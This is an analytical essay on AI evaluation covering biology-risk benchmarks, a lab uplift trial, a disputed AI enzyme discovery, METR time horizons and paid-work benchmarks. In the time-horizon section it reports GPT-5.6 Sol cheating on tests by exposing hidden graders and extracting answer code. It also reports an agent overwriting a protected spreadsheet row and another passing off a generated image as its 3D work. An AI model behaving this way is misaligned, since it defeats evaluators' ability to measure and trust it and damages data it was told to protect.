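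Of the four tests, TroubleshootingBench is the best protected against contamination. Biologists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used that couldn't be found online, then invented a fault for each question. But OpenAI built this test, and gpt-oss had its clearest lead over competitors on it. The ordinary version of gpt-oss also led, so the special training can't fully explain the result. OpenAI did not adapt the competing models or give them all the same tools. Without web browsing, gpt-oss had an open-weight competitor at or near its level on most of the tests.

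The comparison with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, also depended on which tests were used. On OpenAI's four tests, the adapted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. On four tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped to run, including VCT, the two models scored about the same on average.

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refuses to answer such questions, but anyone can download the model and try to remove the refusals.

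### A randomised trial with beginners

A model that finds the error in a written protocol may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

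Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety classifiers. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial is a fairly direct check on what such scores mean for beginners.

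The main outcome was completing three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is consistent with language models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rate they observed, doubling the odds of success would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect that only about 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the trial would still miss the effect 27% of the time. The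 lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The trial also included pipetting and measuring RNA. People with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days earlier in that task. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps.

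After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimate that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. Pooling makes better use of scarce data, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned test with the same result.

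The pooled analysis puts the ratio for completing the whole sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For these models and these beginners, a very large uplift is therefore unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. Multiplying together a ratio of 1.42 for each of the three core tasks would give almost 3, but that calculation assumes that success at each task is independent of success at the others. The same few people probably do well at several tasks.

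### Why good test scores may not help a beginner

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast with written tests. Experts write the test questions in technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Beginners may also not use all of a model's abilities. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped.

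The models also made mistakes in the cloning task, often proposing wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without models, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. During the study, participants who had access to language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

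The trial provides little evidence about models from 2026. Participants did most of their work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them, but neither change guarantees a larger uplift if the main obstacle is practical skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk. Their laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did each task separately, which is easier than running a whole project alone.

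The trial can't be used to rank the models either. Participants could switch between companies' models as they liked, so the trial compares people who had access to language models with people who didn't. To compare two models, researchers would have to give each one to a separate group. If 69% of people using one model succeeded at cell culture and 79% of people using another did, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 300 people per group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If the completion rates for the whole sequence were 7% and 10%, it would take about 1,350 per group.

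Neither Hong and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues measured how a difference in two models' scores relates to a difference in uplift. A ten-point lead on VCT could correspond to a large difference in the laboratory, or to none. Two models with very different scores might help beginners equally if beginners mostly fail because they lack practice. But if they fail because the models give wrong DNA sequences, a model that gets the sequences right could help much more, even if its VCT score is no higher.

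### Judging biological risk

OpenAI has to judge risk without knowing how scores relate to uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could get without it. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities, rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model can give beginners meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats. Most of the tests in Wallace and colleagues measure performance on harmless stand-ins for steps that would probably slow an attacker down, rather than uplift itself.

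OpenAI doesn't rely on any single test, and it also considers how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available. For gpt-oss, the evidence included the expert baselines, SecureBio's tests, and comparisons with o3 and existing open-weight models. It also included results from the adapted version, which was meant to show the most that a skilled attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to existing biological capabilities, and these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

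The argument relies largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. The adapted gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so it was probably below that level too. This conclusion is more robust than one based on a single score, because an error in one test is unlikely to overturn it. But it depends on the assumption that models that rank lower on written tests also provide less uplift, which Wallace and colleagues did not test with people.

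Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the comparison with existing open-weight models. Each new release may be only slightly more capable than the last, but these small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level of capability. A small gap between two systems is evidence that the newer one adds little risk, but it does not show that either is safe.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

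On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial system that researchers turned into a widely used tool for editing genes.

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy noticed a long row of repeated DNA sequences, arranged like the repeats in CRISPR, beside the gene for an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the row of repeats beside its gene.

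In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the Anthropic team's own account, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues conclude that language models can detect anomalies and take the first steps of a biological discovery. Others made stronger claims. Goel's headline calls the find a "gene-editing system", although Goel adds in the article that its function is unknown. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

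Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then disputed that the system was new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The team had not published this work, but Mestre had shared drafts and other details with Claude while using it for writing and coding. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

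If Mestre is right that Claude was trained on his work, Claude may have recalled part of the answer, as a model can when its training data includes benchmark solutions. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre cites the speed of the search and an old dataset that he and Claude had both analysed, but he acknowledges that the overlap could be a coincidence.

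Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that Claude recognised the pattern for itself. Records of its work show it reading the DNA directly, and the researchers found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. These findings make it plausible that Claude could notice the repeats unaided, but they don't rule out that something in its training made this candidate look promising.

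That information may have come from a public source rather than private conversations. The Irish Times reports that a company Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 covering several reverse transcriptases, including these. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so Claude may have encountered the enzyme in public text, though not necessarily the repeats. Anthropic could test for recall by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team found the repeats. If that model also picked out the system, his conversations with Claude could not be the reason.

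Mestre's claim undermines the novelty of the discovery but supports its accuracy, because if his team independently found the same repeats beside the same enzymes, Claude identified a real pattern. The discovery is still one success from a search by hundreds of agents. How reliable Claude is at such work depends on how many other shortlisted candidates prove to be real and new. To compare Claude with another company's model, researchers would have to give both the same databases, tools and computing budget.

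Tests with many problems support claims about this kind of work better than a single discovery does. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* reports that current models match human experts at bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, and that the newest ones solved many problems that a panel of experts could not. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and it notes that no benchmark for scientific agents is yet as widely accepted as SWE-bench is in software engineering. Bioinformatics is also the part of biology most like programming, where Claude models are already strong, so a high score may not carry over to helping a beginner with cell cultures.

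## Agentic work: long tasks, computer use and paid projects

Searching for an unusual enzyme is a long, multi-step task, unlike answering a question on VCT or GPQA Diamond. A model has to plan, use tools, detect its own mistakes and keep track of what it has found. Because a long task requires so many abilities, a good result can look like a measure of general capability. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

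### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The calculation, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For the other tasks, METR relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

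p = σ(β log₂(h/t)).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%.

The average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 24 minutes.

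A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length must make some of these tasks much harder for it.

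The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A horizon from this suite is therefore a narrow result, even though a figure in hours sounds more general than a percentage.

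METR's time horizon is also an imprecise measure. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. If a horizon depended on those 14 tasks alone, a single standard error would change it by almost a factor of two. METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks, and METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, after which the long-run doubling time remained about seven months. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite.

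### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through a desktop or web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could complete a 100-minute programming task could therefore complete only one or two minutes of work at a desktop.

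Growth rates varied less across domains than the time horizons themselves. Computer-use horizons were doubling about as fast as the others, so METR estimated that computer use was roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

Many of these estimates are rough. For some benchmarks, including OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, METR had only an overall score. That is not enough to calculate both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its own suite. METR also points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, whose main skills are almost absent from the benchmarks it used.

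A time horizon had no clear meaning for some kinds of work. Models were not much worse at answering questions about long videos than about short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR suggests that length predicts difficulty when longer tasks have more steps and every step has to succeed. A question about an hour-long video may need no more steps than one about a two-minute video.

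Computer use has improved a lot since that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld, but the tasks in the original take a person only about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of those shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes. In METR's software suite, by contrast, the older Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of many hours.

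Task length only partly explained the difficulty. Of the tasks that a skilled person could do in under half an hour, 11% were easy for the models and 44% were hard. For example, one booking site has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but a model that sees only occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. The benchmark's developers conclude that trends from software tasks transfer "only partially" to general computer use.

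### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even within software, a model's time horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

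| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. At one doubling every four months, the rate METR found for software after 2024, that is about a year and a half of progress, yet all three figures come from the same runs of one model. The choice of figure also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

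No rule for scoring cheating solves the problem. Counting it as failure understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates its ability if it could not. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

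### Completed tasks and partial credit

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the model must claim travel expenses through an old company website. It has to find receipts in email, check them against a bank account, look up employee details in an earlier report and react to a message that arrives partway through. The benchmark's tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The main score counts only tasks in which the model passes every checkpoint, and a second score gives partial credit.

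The table shows results for Claude models and GPT-5.5, each run at its highest reasoning setting with a limit of 500 steps. In some runs, the model could take several actions per step.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% |
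| Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% |

OpenAI reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These appear to be partial-credit scores, since GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% on that measure but completed only 13.0% of tasks. If so, Astra's score is about a third higher than Opus 4.8's on partial credit, though OpenAI tested Astra and the benchmark's developers tested Opus 4.8. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion rate would wrongly suggest that Astra did three and a half times as well.

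The size of a gap between two models can also depend heavily on whether it is measured by partial credit or full completion. Suppose each task has 27 checkpoints, and model A passes each one independently 98% of the time and model B 95% of the time. They are three points apart on partial credit, but A completes 58% of tasks and B completes 25%. Real checkpoints are far from independent. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit and completed a fifth of the tasks. If the checkpoints were independent, it would have completed almost none, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

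The ranking of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 depends on the score used. With several actions per step, Opus 4.7 is ahead by 5.2 points on completed tasks and behind by 0.6 on partial credit. Neither difference is strong evidence of a capability gap. With 108 tasks, the standard error of the 5.2-point lead is about 4.9 points, and the lead shrinks to almost nothing when Opus 4.7 can take only one action per step. More steps would probably not have helped GPT-5.5, whose completion rate was about the same with 150, 300 and 500 steps.

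The two models also had different strengths. GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit on tasks that require visual precision (51.2 to 43.9), while Opus 4.7 earned more on tasks that require stopping to ask the user something (52.0 to 43.1), though there were only six of these. GPT-5.5 often edited files directly with code, which led it to overwrite a protected spreadsheet row in a purchasing task. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed a colleague's approval of a purchase.

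A model can often choose between code and the mouse, so its score can depend on which tools the harness provides. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) runs OSWorld 2.0 with a command line as well as the graphical interface, unlike most of the official baselines. It also uses a different model to play the user and to judge some of the results. Its scores and the official ones are therefore measured under different conditions, although both are reported as OSWorld 2.0 results.

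### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's GDPval measures how often a model's work is at least as good as an industry professional's. The website Future Humanism reports scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to 240 freelance projects in fields such as 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the professional's.

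Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of RLI projects. The same model thus matched professionals on 71% of one set of paid work but on almost none of another. Different judges may explain some of this difference, but the type of work probably explains more, since many RLI projects require a model to operate professional graphics or audio software. A high score on either benchmark would still not show that a model could take over a profession. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores to rise with real usefulness but warn that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

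Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models on an Elo scale. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 points on this test, although the two scored 61 and 60 on the company's general index. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Opus 5 was behind Fable 5 on factual knowledge, so a buyer who needed a reference source might reasonably prefer Fable 5.

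When RLI came out, the scores were too low to rank the systems. Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the agent Manus (six of 240 projects), 2.1% for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (five each) and 1.7% for GPT-5 (four). Scores have since risen enough to show some differences. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 projects), GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83% (50) and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 17.92% (43). The standard error of a difference between two such scores is nearly four points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

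### Do the rankings match those on software?

RLI and SWE-bench Verified rank Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same order. In mid-2026, their RLI scores were 15.8%, 8.3% and 6.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Digital Applied (2026) lists 95.0% for Fable 5, 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and a lower score for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is similar on both benchmarks when measured by odds of success, which are about 2.1 times as high for Fable 5 on RLI and 2.4 times as high on SWE-bench Verified. The lead looks much larger on RLI if only the raw scores are compared, because Fable 5's score there is almost double.

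That agreement may be partly a coincidence. To reach 95%, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's audit found flawed. Opus 4.8 could reach its score by passing only 25 of them, so some of Fable 5's lead may not reflect better programming.

The newer models also keep the same order on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.1 ahead of Fable 5. But the improvements differ in size. According to Vellum, Fable 5 scored 42.0% on that test, almost 14 points below Fable 5.1. On RLI, the difference between those two models was about two points.

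The order is different on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. In June, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of its tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and Fable 5 passed 22.0% in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. GPT-5.5 scored 23.0% and 21.1% in two other harnesses, so the harness alone could reverse that lead. The type of task may matter too, because only about a third of the exam's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, and the exam therefore gives less weight to the design work that makes up much of RLI.

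Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists newer results in which Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of 122 tasks and Astra passed 42.6%, a difference of one task. With partial credit, Astra leads 73.1% to 71.6%. On RLI, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project. These two benchmarks of paid work, which have 362 tasks in total, therefore do not establish which model is better.

RLI also has fairness problems. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety changed the harness to give models control of a full desktop, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a client would. It also set a budget of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they mean that the rise in the best score from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months combines better models with better conditions. The Center did not publish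 a rerun of the older models that would separate the two.

The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, although people had accepted only 6.25% and 8.33% of their work. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but almost tripled GPT-5.5's score. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model. The model itself was crude and misshapen, but a judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating such software.

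### Engineering without a research result

AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also answer open questions. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent using Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit to rent processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

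The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. Both authors found the initial hypotheses sensible but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because the agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that did not follow. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

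Anyone who judged these agents only by their engineering would have overestimated them as researchers, but the rejections alone would have hidden how much they could do. Experts underestimated the agents beforehand. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the work and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either, and it raised many of the same objections. The agents responded to most of them by adding caveats.

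### Why a long run fails

A model that submits a wrong expense claim may not have understood an accounting rule. It may have understood the rule but forgotten it 200 steps later, or the harness may have deleted the relevant message. All three failures lower the score by the same amount, but only the first is evidence about the model's knowledge of accounting.

Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 61% of such tasks, while a model at 99% completes 37%. This looks like a large gap in ability, even though the models are almost equal on any single step. A single step that a model cannot do at all, such as transcribing a piece of music, can also make a whole project fail even if the model does everything else well.

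OSWorld 2.0 tried to separate the causes of failure by examining the records of each run. For every difficulty in a task, it marked whether the model had handled it, failed because of it, or never really faced it. If a model gives up before the image-editing stage, the run provides no evidence about its skill at editing images. The same caution applies to the simulated network attack on which DeepSeek V4 Pro stalled.

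The developers found that agents usually failed because they lost track of an instruction, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check the result. They seldom failed for lack of basic skill with the mouse or with code. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and fixing mistakes.

A fault in the harness forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost part of the agent's working memory, so Kirgis and colleagues had to consider the harness as a possible cause of the bad papers. The papers were about equally bad despite this difference, which suggests the restarts were not the main reason. The researchers also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the entire $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran weak experiments and found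 nothing new. This one extra run makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Even with full records, people can disagree about why a model failed. Some of the collaborators blamed the failures on a lack of creativity, and others on poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea. To help identify the cause, researchers could restart a failed run from the halfway point with the correct work so far, or remind the model of the fact it had forgotten. If the model then succeeded, the likely cause would be memory or planning, but if it failed again at the same step, a missing skill would be more likely.

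### The case for one ability behind long tasks

These similar failures can also be read as evidence that a software time horizon measures something general, even though the tasks are narrow. In both office work and machine-learning research, agents lost track of instructions and noticed problems without properly correcting them. If the same weaknesses limit models in such different fields, a model that overcomes them should improve in all those fields at once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which would be useful in almost any long project.

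METR's comparison of domains offers some support, since horizons grew at similar rates in programming, mathematics and computer use. The RLI rankings also offer some support, because they mostly match the rankings on software tests even though few RLI projects involve programming. Epoch AI's analysis of many benchmarks found a component on which agentic tests had high weights, as would be expected if those tests shared something beyond general ability. In Zhu's statistical test, however, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

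Similar growth in time horizons is weaker evidence of a shared underlying ability than similar rankings are, because horizons, like benchmark scores, can rise together without one. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, and concluded that a time horizon does not describe this kind of work. If keeping a long task on course were the main limit in every field, success should have fallen on longer projects. Models finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly.

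Both findings make sense if long tasks require the skills for each step and the ability to keep the whole task on course. Current models have most of the individual skills needed for software, so their ability to stay on course is often the limit, and task length predicts failure well. In animation or 3D design, a missing skill may stop a model in a short project as easily as in a long one. A longer software horizon would then be good evidence of progress on long tasks only in fields where a model already has the basic skills.

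A direct test would compare models of similar general ability to see whether those with longer software horizons also complete more long projects in other fields. The published scores do not yet allow this, because models with results on both METR's suite and RLI, such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, completed fewer than 5% of the RLI projects, and in early September 2026 METR still had not listed a horizon for GPT-5.5.
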